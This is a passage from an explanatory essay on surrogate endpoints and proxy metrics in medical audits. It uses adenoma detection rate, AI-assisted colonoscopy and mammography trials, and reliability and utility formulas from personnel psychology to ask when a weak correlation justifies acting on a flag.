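With several trials, researchers can check. For patient $j$ in trial $i$, Buyse and colleagues write

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the proxy in that trial, $\beta_i$ is its effect on the target, the $\mu$ terms are the trial's starting levels, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are the differences between patients that treatment does not account for. Two squared correlations follow:

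$$R^2_{\text{indiv}} = \frac{\sigma_{ST}^2}{\sigma_{SS}\,\sigma_{TT}}, \qquad R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{d_{ab}^2}{d_{aa}\,d_{bb}}$$

The individual-level figure uses the variances and covariance of the $\varepsilon$ terms to measure whether patients with better proxy values also have better outcomes. The trial-level figure, given here in its simpler form, uses the variances and covariance of the effects $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ to measure whether treatments that move the proxy further also move the target further. Anyone planning to raise a proxy needs the trial-level figure, which can be low even when the individual-level figure is high.

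For ovarian cancer, Buyse and colleagues treated hospitals in the larger trials as small trials and found a trial-level value of about 0.94 and an individual-level value of 0.89. They accepted time to progression as a surrogate, although it saved little time because most patients died within a year of progression. For loss of sight, they tested vision at six months as a surrogate for vision at one year. The values were 0.69 and 0.48, which they judged too low.

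If the audit scores doctors, the association across doctors takes the place of the individual-level figure. A trial-level figure for ADR would need several programmes that raised it by different amounts, each with a comparison group and a count of later cancers. Suppose five such programmes existed, with these invented results:

| Programme | ADR gained, in points ($\alpha$) | Interval cancers prevented per 10,000 patients ($\beta$) |
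|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 5 |
| E | 10 | 4 |

The trial-level figure is the square of the correlation between the two columns:

$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \frac{16^2}{40\times 10} = 0.64$$

The best-fitting line is $\beta = 0.6 + 0.4\alpha$. For a sixth programme that raised ADR by five points, it predicts 2.6 cancers prevented per 10,000 patients. But the five results scatter around the line, and the 95% prediction interval runs from 1.3 extra cancers to 6.5 prevented, so an auditor could not be confident that the sixth programme had prevented any cancers.

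How large a gain in ADR would be enough? Statisticians call the answer the surrogate threshold effect. Molenberghs, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *The Meta-analytic Framework for the Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, define it as the effect on the proxy, $\alpha_0$, at which the lower limit of the prediction for the target reaches zero:

$$E(\beta_0\mid\alpha_0) - z\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\beta_0\mid\alpha_0)} = 0$$

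The multiplier $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval when there are many trials, and 3.18 when there are only five. In the example, the threshold is about 8.8 points of ADR, even if we treat each programme's results as exact. It would be about 3.9 points if we knew the line and the scatter around it perfectly. Molenberghs and colleagues use this difference to distinguish a surrogate's potential validity from its practical validity. The threshold is more useful to an auditor than $R^2$ because it is in the units of the proxy, so the auditor can judge whether any realistic programme would reach it.

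### The surrogate paradox

A treatment may make the target worse even if it raises the proxy and a higher proxy improves the target. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines this surrogate paradox in terms of average causal effects. The result is stronger than the point that correlation isn't causation, because the paradox can occur even when the proxy is known to improve the target on average.

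A quota can raise the average adenoma detection rate (ADR) and still increase cancers, even without a harmful side effect. Suppose ten doctors with equal numbers of patients are given a quota. Eight raise their ADR by five points by finding growths that would never have mattered, which prevents no cancers. The other two see high-risk patients, and their ADR falls by five points because the quota leaves them less time. For these two, each point of ADR prevents one cancer per 10,000 patients. Across all ten doctors, average ADR rises by three points, and an extra point prevents an average of 0.2 cancers per 10,000 patients. Yet the quota causes one additional cancer per 10,000 patients, because ADR fell for the only two doctors whose ADR affects cancer.

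*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, among both treated and untreated people, those with higher proxy scores must do at least as well as those with lower scores. Second, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of proxy scores upwards, not just the average. Third, at any given score, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. Proxy scores alone can confirm only the second condition. Checking the other two requires outcome data from treated people, which the proxy was supposed to make unnecessary. Statisticians have continued to look for conditions that are easier to check, and *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) surveys their attempts. A treatment that helps on average may also harm particular people, a version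 of the problem that *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) examines.

### Doctors who raised their ADR

The closest thing to a direct test for ADR is a Polish study, *Increased Rate of Adenoma Detection Associates With Reduced Risk of Colorectal Cancer*. Kaminski and colleagues followed 294 doctors in the national screening programme, who performed 146,860 colonoscopies between 2004 and 2008. Each doctor received yearly feedback with benchmarks. The researchers divided ADRs into fifths and counted a doctor as improved if they moved up at least one fifth or stayed in the top one. By that definition, 219 doctors, about three-quarters, improved.

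Their patients had a lower risk of interval cancer than the other doctors' patients (hazard ratio 0.63, 95% interval 0.45–0.88) and a lower risk of dying from one (0.50, 0.27–0.95). MDedge's *Improved adenoma detection rate found protective against interval cancers, death* reports a fall from 25.3 interval cancers per 100,000 person-years to 7.1 when doctors eventually reached the top fifth. Kaminski and colleagues concluded that their findings "prove the causal relationship" between adenoma detection rate and interval cancer.

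The study doesn't establish that raising a doctor's ADR reduces interval cancers. Doctors who began in the top fifth and stayed there counted as improved, so the hazard ratio of 0.63 mixes the effect of improving with the effect of having been good all along. The study also compares different doctors, and those who respond to feedback may become more careful in several ways at once, which the analysis can't separate from the effect of a higher ADR. Every doctor received the feedback, so no control group shows what would have happened without it. There were also only 168 interval cancers, of which 44 were fatal.

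The doctors also started from a low level. According to NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate*, the top fifth began at an ADR of 24.6%. That is below today's European minimum. The results make it fairly likely that feedback helps patients of doctors who find very few adenomas, but they provide little evidence on whether raising a doctor's ADR from 40% to 50% helps.

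Taiwan's data cover a wider range of ADR. *Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* reports that average ADR rose from 24.6% in 2004 to 51.3% in 2019, while cancers after colonoscopy fell 70%, from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 person-years, between 2004 and 2018. Corley's slope of 3% per point would predict a fall of about 56% for the same rise in ADR. The two figures come from very different groups of patients, but the gap may also partly reflect other changes in those years. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of ADR.

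Randomised trials could separate these influences, but those that have tried to improve detection mostly measured only the proxy. *Effect of an E-learning resource on endoscopists' proximal serrated polyp detection rate* reports a Dutch trial that randomly assigned 116 doctors either to take a one-hour online course on serrated polyps or not. The detection rate rose from 13.6% to 17.1% among doctors offered the course and from 13.8% to 15.4% among the others. Without the control group, the course would have appeared nearly twice as effective as it was. Later cancers were not the trial's main outcome. In an earlier study of feedback to doctors, *The Impact of Colonoscopy Quality Control Table on Adenoma Detection Rates*, ADR rose mainly because doctors found more flat adenomas and adenomas under 5 mm, while detection of the most abnormal adenomas did not improve.

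Removing growths probably prevents some cancers. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly invited some of its 84,583 participants to a single screening colonoscopy. The invitation reduced bowel cancer by 19% over 13 years but did not significantly reduce deaths, according to GI & Hepatology News' *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. Because the trial compared offering a colonoscopy with not offering one, it did not test whether finding more growths during the examination is better.

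### Software that raises ADR

Computer-aided detection (CADe) comes close to an experiment that changes only the proxy, because it raises ADR while leaving the doctor's training, instruments and habits much as they were. The software analyses live video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, summarise 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients:

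| Share of colonoscopies that found at least one | Without CADe | With CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma (the ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Harmless polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |

ADR rose by eight percentage points, while the detection of advanced growths (advanced adenomas or advanced serrated lesions) rose by 1.2. The increases are a little closer in relative terms, with pooled estimates of 21% for ADR and 16% for advanced growths (interval 2% to 32%). But most of the extra growths the software finds are small, and the average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, from 0.12 to 0.13, a difference that could be due to chance.

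If finding the extra adenomas prevented as much cancer as finding those that separate a high-ADR doctor from a low-ADR one, Corley's slope would imply about 22% fewer interval cancers ($0.97^8 \approx 0.78$). That assumption is very uncertain, because high-ADR doctors' patients may have fewer interval cancers partly because these doctors are more careful in general, and a box on the screen does not make a doctor more careful.

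None of the 44 trials measured cancer, so researchers estimated the benefit with a computer model that simulated 100,000 people in their sixties over ten years. The model predicted 82 bowel cancers per 10,000 people without the software and 71 with it, with an interval around the difference from 35 fewer cancers to 17 more. Predicted deaths fell from 15 to 13 per 10,000, again with an interval that includes an increase. The researchers took the effect of ADR on cancer from an observational study of doctors. The estimate of 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 therefore rests on the assumption that extra adenomas found by software protect patients as much as extra adenomas found by better doctors, and it is not evidence that they do.

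The burden of extra follow-up is better established than the reduction in cancer. In the model, 635 more people per 10,000 needed follow-up colonoscopies (interval 582 to 688). That is 58 more people in follow-up for each cancer prevented, if the model's estimate of prevented cancers is correct. The benefit looked even smaller for people examined after a positive stool test, whose ten-year cancer risk fell from 5.82% to 5.77%, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk*.

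The software also changes what ADR measures. A doctor with an ADR of 30% who gets the average relative increase of 21% from the software reaches about 36%, which passes the American minimum of 35%, without becoming more careful. The studies that validated ADR measured what doctors could find without the software.

### Three panels, one body of evidence

In 2025 three expert panels made recommendations based on these trials and this model, and reached three different conclusions. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) and a panel convened with the medical journal The BMJ worked from the same systematic review (The Hospitalist, 2025), and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) used the BMJ panel's evidence tables.

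AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation. Its panel called the rise in ADR "an important surrogate outcome" but had very little certainty about the effect on cancers and deaths, which it considered the critical outcomes. The BMJ panel (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*) made a weak recommendation against routine use. It reasoned that the benefits were small and uncertain and that many patients would probably face extra follow-up. ESGE's panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour, limited to screening and follow-up of earlier polyps.

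The panels agreed that the software raises ADR and that little was known about its effect on cancer, but they disagreed about what patients would want. The BMJ panel thought most well-informed patients would decline the software because the benefit was doubtful and the burden likely. The ESGE panel thought most people who had already agreed to a colonoscopy would accept the burden for a chance of avoiding cancer. Neither panel had studies of patients' preferences about the software, so both were guessing. The panels' membership may also have mattered. ESGE chose its panel from its own members with expertise in colonoscopy, while the BMJ panel included three patients and seven specialists in research methods.

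Of the three positions, AGA's best fits the evidence on the proxy, because a rise in ADR produced in a new way doesn't show that cancers have fallen. But a clinic still has to decide whether to use the software, and "no recommendation" doesn't help it decide.

### What newer trials add

Later trials have weakened the case for equating ADR with benefit. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested software on 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals that already had high ADRs. ADR was 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The gain came from adenomas of 5 mm or less, and the number of advanced adenomas was about the same. Even so, under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group were due for another colonoscopy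 within three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the other group. ADR rose most among less experienced doctors, from 47.9% to 58.0%.

*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two further trials in people with a positive stool test, and software did not increase the detection of advanced growths in either. In a trial of 914 patients at private practices, ADR barely changed (34.5% against 32.9%; *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*). In a trial of 1,399 people reported in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, ADR did not change, but doctors using the software found serrated lesions in 9.0% of patients, against 6.0% without it, a possible benefit that ADR alone would not show.

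Some results are encouraging. *EAGLE Trial Demonstrates Olympus CADDIE AI Enhances Detection of High-Risk Colorectal Lesions*, a promotional account, reports that a trial of 841 patients in four European countries found a higher ADR and better detection of some high-risk growths. The effect on ADR also differs between software products. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials and reports that the three products with the best-supported results raised ADR by between 15% and 26%.

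*Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of detection software for the British body that advises on health technology, and found no data on interval cancers or deaths. This is mainly because a trial measuring those outcomes would have to be very large. In the model, cancers after colonoscopy fell from 34 to 23 per 10,000 over ten years. A trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, which is more than the 44 earlier trials enrolled in total.

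One study reported a large fall in cancers. Butt and colleagues compared more than 1.5 million American patients examined in 2022–2025, when clinics were adopting the software, with as many examined in 2015–2019. Interval cancers affected 0.11% of the later group and 0.21% of the earlier one, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026). But the study compared two periods, rather than patients examined with and without the software. The researchers counted cancers for up to 36 months after the examination, and nobody examined in 2025 could yet have been followed for that long. Adenomas were also recorded in only 3.6% of the later patients, about a tenth of the usual American rate, so most must be missing from the records. The fall of nearly half is also more than twice what Corley's slope would predict from an eight-point rise in ADR.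 Butt said, correctly, that the data show an association in time and not causation.

Better evidence is coming. Puig and Pellisé point to a large study called ACCEPT, and researchers in Hong Kong are re-examining patients three years after a randomised trial, according to TrialX's *Longterm Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-assisted Colonoscopy on Adenoma Recurrence*. The Hong Kong researchers will count new growths, which are still a proxy but a closer one to cancer than ADR. AGA plans to update its guideline as data on patient outcomes appear, and the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (2026) released its own draft guidance for comment in June.

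### A trial that did count interval cancers

Breast screening has the kind of trial that colonoscopy lacks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., January 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women whose mammograms were randomly assigned to be read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The AI-supported readings detected 80.5% of the cancers found at screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for the standard readings, and false alarms did not increase. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial is compatible with no reduction.

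These percentages give a rough estimate of how much the extra detection helped. With standard reading, screening found about 2.8 cancers for every interval cancer ($73.8/26.2$). With AI it found about 4.1 ($80.5/19.5$), and interval cancers were 12% less common, so AI-supported reading found about 29% more cancers at screening. For every seven extra cancers found, there was about one fewer interval cancer. Some of the other six would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may still have helped. Others might never have caused symptoms.

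The share of cancers caught at screening can exaggerate AI's benefit. If AI had found those 29% more cancers without preventing any interval cancers, the share would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78.4%, more than two-thirds of the improvement. Mammography's proxy is also closer to the outcome than ADR is, because it counts cancers, whereas most of the extra adenomas that colonoscopy software finds are small and may never become cancer.

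## When is a weak correlation strong enough to act on?

A low correlation can mean that the proxy is poor, but it can also arise because researchers could only measure the outcome roughly, the auditees differed little, or their patients were not comparable. An auditor has to work out which of these explanations apply before deciding how to act. If noise has lowered a correlation from 0.6 to 0.3, the proxy can support stronger action than one whose true correlation is 0.3.

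### Noise in the outcome

Reliability is the share of variation in a measured score that reflects real differences between auditees and not chance. *The Reliability of Provider Profiling* (2009), a tutorial by Adams for the research institute RAND, writes it as a ratio of variances:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between auditees}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between auditees}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

This ratio equals the squared correlation between the measured score and the true value. A score with a reliability of 0.64 therefore correlates at 0.8 with what it is supposed to measure. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them, and the attenuation formula gives the amount:

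$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{proxy}}\,R_{\text{target}}}$$

Psychologists have long used this formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation. The 1926 textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives several versions of the correction.

The effect is large for interval cancers. Suppose each doctor can expect $m$ of them, and the standard deviation of doctors' real cancer rates is a fraction $c$ of the average rate. Real differences then contribute a variance of $(cm)^2$ to the counts and chance contributes $m$, so the reliability of the count is

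$$R_{\text{target}} = \frac{c^2m^2}{c^2m^2+m} = \frac{c^2m}{c^2m+1}$$

The California records of Corley and colleagues contain about 5.2 interval cancers per doctor. If the true spread is 25%, the reliability is $0.325/1.325$, or about 0.25. Even a perfect proxy, measured without error, would correlate with the cancer counts at only about 0.5 ($\sqrt{0.25}$). Raising that maximum to 0.9 would require about 68 interval cancers per doctor, thirteen times as many.

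Those figures are for a doctor who did an average number of colonoscopies, but the number per doctor ranged from 355 to 6,005. At the same assumed spread, the least busy doctor could expect about one interval cancer, with a reliability near 0.05, and the busiest about 15, with a reliability near 0.5.

The 25% spread is an assumption, but a plausible one. Doctors' ADRs in California had a standard deviation of roughly eight points, and at 3% lower risk per point, that alone would produce a spread of about 24%. Doctors probably differ in other ways that ADR misses, so the real spread may be larger. If it were 50%, the ceiling would rise to 0.75, but ADR would account for a smaller part of the differences, and its true correlation with risk would be about 0.5. The correlation in a doctor-by-doctor plot would be a little under 0.5 with a 25% spread and a little under 0.4 with a 50% spread, so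 the plot alone could not show whether ADR was an almost perfect proxy or a moderate one.

An auditor who wants to know how well flags will work should correct the correlation for noise in the outcome but not in the proxy. The audit exists to protect patients from real differences in risk, not from chance variation in the cancer counts. But the auditor will still be using the noisy proxy, so correcting for its noise would exaggerate how well it works. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability, so a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome whose reliability is 0.25 becomes $0.3/0.5 = 0.6$. This also magnifies the uncertainty. With 136 doctors, the 95% interval around an observed 0.3 runs from about 0.14 to 0.45, so the corrected value could range from 0.28 to 0.89, even if the reliability figure is exactly right.

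Another way round the problem is to report the slope, which is how much the outcome changes for each step in the proxy. Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) did this in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* for 34 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Experienced doctors read the records of 100 deaths at each trust and judged how many were avoidable. A sample of 100 deaths gives a noisy estimate when only a few are avoidable. Random noise of this kind in the outcome pulls the correlation towards zero but leaves the slope right on average, whereas random noise in the proxy pulls both towards zero.

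### Doctors who are too alike, and patients who are not

A correlation also depends on how much the auditees differ. If a proxy has a correlation $r$ in a whole group, and a study covers a part of the group in which the proxy's standard deviation is only a fraction $u$ as large, the correlation in the study will be

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

If the true correlation across all doctors is 0.5, a study that includes only the half with the higher ADRs will find a correlation of 0.33, because the standard deviation of ADR in that half is about 60% of that across all doctors. Each point of ADR is still associated with the same amount of protection. This effect, called restricted range, is likely wherever an earlier audit has removed the weakest performers or pushed everyone above a minimum. It can also explain why studies in different places find different correlations. Corley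 and colleagues note that more than 80% of their doctors had an ADR of at least 20%, compared with 14% of doctors in the first Polish study.

Whether to correct the correlation for range restriction depends on whom the audit will cover. The whole-group correlation is the right one if the audit will cover new applicants as well as accredited doctors. If it will cover only doctors who have already passed, the auditor should use 0.33, because correcting it to 0.5 would overstate how well the proxy will work. A proxy can also weaken as providers improve. The RAND tutorial warns that reliability may fall because providers become more alike while the noise stays the same.

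Differences between patients can weaken or strengthen a correlation. Having many older patients can hide the benefit of a doctor's careful work. The benefit can also be exaggerated if patients are healthier and arrive with cleaner bowels, because clean bowels raise ADR and good health lowers the cancer rate even if the doctor is no more careful than others.

Adjustment for such differences can change who gets flagged. In Dutch hip-fracture care, nine hospitals had death rates significantly above the average before adjustment, according to *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*. After adjustment eight did, and only three of those were among the original nine. Of five stroke services flagged for high mortality in *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios*, three stayed flagged after researchers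 adjusted for stroke severity. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* points out that adjustment covers only what hospitals can identify and measure accurately, and that it can increase the bias it is meant to remove. For example, a hospital that records its patients' other illnesses more thoroughly will appear to have sicker patients and so a lower adjusted death rate.

Noise and patient mix both distort the proxy, and a simulation gives an idea of how much. In *Which is the better polyp detection metric*, MacKenzie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) simulated doctors with a known ability, defined as the chance of finding an adenoma that is there, and gave them patients like those in the New Hampshire colonoscopy registry. They then compared each doctor's ADR with that ability.

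| Colonoscopies per doctor | Correlation of unadjusted ADR with true ability | After adjustment for patient mix |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

At 50 colonoscopies, chance is the main problem and adjustment hardly helps. At 1,000, most of the chance variation has gone, and a good part of what remains comes from differences between patients, which more examinations would not remove. The correlations are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the simulated abilities ran evenly from 35% to 99%, and real doctors with the same training and accreditation are likely to be more alike.

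MacKenzie and colleagues also tried shrinkage, a standard remedy for small numbers. It moves each doctor's rate towards the group average, and moves it further when the rate is less reliable:

$$\text{estimate} = R\times\text{own rate} + (1-R)\times\text{group average}$$

Suppose the group's average ADR is 30% and true ADRs have a standard deviation of eight points. If a doctor scores 20% on 50 colonoscopies, the score has a reliability of about 0.6, and shrinking it toward the group average gives an estimated true ADR of 24%. With 500 colonoscopies, the reliability rises to about 0.94 and the estimate is 20.6%. In the simulation of one year's data, where some doctors had only 30 examinations, the correlation with true ability was 0.73 for the plain ADR, 0.77 after adjustment for patient mix, and 0.88 after both adjustment and shrinkage. Shrinkage cannot improve the ranking if every doctor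 has the same number of examinations. It also makes a poor doctor with few patients harder to identify, because that doctor will look nearly average until there are more results.

### What a truly weak proxy can pick out

Suppose the correlation is still low after all this. The auditor then needs the predictive value of a flag, which is the share of flagged auditees that really are poor. Measure the proxy and the target in standard deviations from their averages, with higher numbers meaning worse, and assume that both follow the normal bell curve. An auditee with proxy score $x$ will have an expected target score of $rx$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ around it. If the auditor flags the worst 10% on the proxy, and "poor" means the worst 10% on the target, both lines fall at 1.28 standard deviations. The predictive value is the average, over everyone flagged, of the chance of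 being past the second line:

$$PV = \frac{1}{0.10}\int_{1.28}^{\infty}\Phi\!\left(\frac{rx-1.28}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. You can check the formula roughly by hand. The average flagged auditee has a proxy score of 1.755. At $r=0.3$ the expected target score is 0.53, which is 0.755 below the line, or 0.79 times the remaining standard deviation of 0.954. The chance of a target score above the line is therefore about 21%, compared with 22% from the full calculation.

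| Correlation between proxy and target | Flags truly in the worst 10% | Flags truly in the worst 20% | Flags truly in the worse half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 25% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 37% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 60% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, 78% of flags fall on auditees outside the worst tenth, and nearly three in ten fall on auditees who are better than average. The audit flags as many auditees as there are in the worst tenth, so it also misses 78% of that tenth. It still finds more than twice as many of them as a random draw would.

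Flagged auditees may also be only a little worse than the rest. At $r=0.3$, they average about half a standard deviation worse than the whole group. If the standard deviation of doctors' true interval cancer rates is 25% of the mean, flagged doctors have about 13% more interval cancers than average, or 5.9 compared with 5.2.

Hospital death rates seem to be about this weak as a guide to avoidable deaths. England has used two standardised ratios of actual deaths to the number expected for a hospital's patients, the HSMR and the SHMI. In a study by Hogan and colleagues, reviewers judged 3.6% of deaths avoidable, and this share was on average 0.3 percentage points higher in a trust with an HSMR ten points higher (95% interval −0.2 to 0.7). When planning the study, the researchers had assumed a standard deviation of ten points for the HSMR and two percentage points for the avoidable share, which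 gives a correlation of $0.3/2 = 0.15$. If the avoidable share varies half as much between trusts as they assumed, the correlation is 0.3. With correlations between 0.15 and 0.3, a flag on the worst tenth of trusts would have a predictive value of between 15% and 22%. The interval for the slope includes zero, so the HSMR may have no predictive value at all. The reviewers could also have looked up a trust's ratio, which might have made the link seem stronger than it is.

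### From hiring tests to the value of a decision

Industrial psychologists worked out most of the answer for hiring. In the 1930s, they usually rated a test by $1-\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the proportion by which it reduces the error in predicting one person's performance. A test that correlates 0.5 with performance reduces this error by only 13%, and one that correlates 0.3 reduces it by 5%. Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, thought this index made people too pessimistic, since an employer doesn't need to predict each applicant's performance exactly and just wants a larger share of the people hired to turn out well.

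They published tables for this purpose, which give the share of successful hires for each combination of three numbers: the correlation between test and performance (which psychologists call the test's validity), the share of employees who would be satisfactory without the test (the base rate), and the share of applicants the employer hires (the selection ratio). If half of ordinary recruits are satisfactory and the employer hires the top 30% on a test with a correlation of 0.5, 74% of the new recruits will be satisfactory. If the employer hires only the top 10%, the figure is 84%. A weak test becomes more useful as the employer hires a smaller share of applicants. The same tables work for audits if "satisfactory" is read as "poor" and "hired" as "flagged". For a base rate and selection ratio of 10%, they give the 13%, 22% and 39% above.

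The tables have a limitation that matters for audits. They treat every satisfactory employee as equally good, and every unsatisfactory one as equally bad, so they cannot say what a better selection is worth. Hubert Brogden dealt with this in 1949, and Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser extended the method in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, first published in 1957. Cabrera and Raju, in *Utility Analysis*, give the resulting formula for the gain over random hiring:

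$$\Delta U = N_s\, SD_Y\, r\,\bar{X}_s - N C$$

$N_s$ is the number of people hired, $SD_Y$ is the standard deviation of job performance measured in money, $\bar{X}_s$ is the average standardised test score of those hired, $N$ is the number tested, and $C$ is the cost of each test. The gain before costs is proportional to $r$, so a test with a correlation of 0.3 delivers 30% of the benefit of a perfect one, compared with 5% under the old index.

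The formula also shows why no fixed value of $r$ can count as "good enough". In one of Cabrera and Raju's examples, an employer takes the top 40% of applicants. A test with a correlation of 0.25 is worth 7,243 per person hired for a job in which performance varies by 30,000 a year, while a test with a correlation of 0.65 is worth only 3,139 if performance varies by 5,000. Schmidt (1979) makes the general point that a test's value depends on the situation in which it is used, which general interpretations of the correlation ignore.

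In utility analysis, supervisors asked to put a money value on good and average performance give widely different answers, and Cabrera and Raju report that managers have been slow to accept the results of the analysis. The standard formula also counts only the employer's gains and costs, so it leaves out the harm to an applicant whom the test wrongly rejects. That omission may be tolerable in hiring, where the applicant can try elsewhere, but an auditor has to count the serious harm to a doctor who wrongly loses a licence.

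### A rule for acting on a flag

Let $p$ be the predictive value of a flag. Let $B$ be the benefit of applying the consequence to a poor auditee, after subtracting what it costs, and $C$ the cost of applying it to a good one. Out of every 100 flags, $100p$ produce the benefit and $100(1-p)$ produce the cost. Flagging is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

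The next example uses invented amounts and the flags from a proxy with a correlation of 0.3. When the proxy flags a doctor, a senior colleague could watch recordings of the doctor's examinations and offer training if they are poor, or the doctor could lose their licence.

| | Closer look | Loss of licence |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the doctor is poor ($B$) | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost if the doctor is good ($C$) | $2,000 | $400,000 |
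| Predictive value needed | 17% | 80% |
| Predictive value at $r=0.3$ | 22% | 22% |
| Net result per 100 flags | $64,000 gained | $29 million lost |

The same flags are strong enough evidence to justify a closer look but far too weak to justify revoking a licence. The proxy is equally accurate in both columns, but a mistaken review wastes some time, while a mistaken revocation ends a career and deprives patients of a good doctor. A proxy with a correlation of 0.1 would not justify even a closer look, because its predictive value is 13% and a closer look requires 17%. Even a correlation of 0.95 would give a predictive value of 78%, slightly below what revocation requires.

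The two amounts are hard to estimate, but the rule uses only their ratio. The auditor needs a predictive value of one in six if wrongly flagging a good doctor does a fifth as much harm as catching a poor one does good, and four in five if it does four times as much. An auditor who is unsure of the ratio can check how far it would have to move to change the decision. For the closer look at $r=0.3$, the decision would change only if $C$ exceeded about 28% of $B$.

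The benefit also depends on whether the training improves the doctor's performance. If the spread is 25%, doctors in the true worst tenth would have about 44% more interval cancers than average, so fully correcting one doctor's performance could prevent many interval cancers over a career. If the training changes nothing, $B$ is negative even for a poor doctor, because the review still costs money, and no proxy can make the audit worthwhile.

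If a review were worthwhile at any predictive value above 8%, it would be worthwhile even for doctors chosen at random, since 10% of them are in the worst tenth. In that case, the auditor should review everybody and save the cost of the proxy. The share of doctors flagged also matters. The 22% is an average over the whole flagged group, but a doctor exactly at the cut-off has only a 17% chance of being in the worst tenth. In this example, that is just about enough to justify a review, so flagging a larger share would add reviews that are not worthwhile.

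The rule also explains why attempts to set one minimum reliability for all purposes have not produced agreement. *Physician Cost Profiling* (Adams, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2010) found that most doctors in data from four Massachusetts health plans had cost scores too unreliable to meet the common minimums, so the plans ran a substantial risk of misclassifying doctors. Yet a later RAND report says there is no agreement on what level is acceptable. There probably should not be a single level, because a score too unreliable for choosing which doctors an insurer will pay for may be good enough for choosing whose bills to read.

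### A second measure, and a second look

A second proxy can raise the predictive value, provided it isn't a copy of the first. If the two proxies correlate with the target at $r_1$ and $r_2$, and with each other at $r_{12}$, the best weighted sum of them has a correlation with the target of

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2+r_2^2-2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1-r_{12}^2}}$$

If two proxies each correlate at 0.3 with the outcome and are uncorrelated with each other, combining them gives a correlation of 0.42 and raises the predictive value from 22% to about 28%. If they correlate with each other at 0.5, the combination reaches 0.35 and the predictive value is about 24%. At 0.9, the second proxy adds almost nothing. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) applied this reasoning to 85 years of hiring research, estimating how well a test of general mental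 ability predicts job performance when paired with each of 18 other methods. For colonoscopy, the Dutch results are a good reason to score serrated polyp detection as well as ADR.

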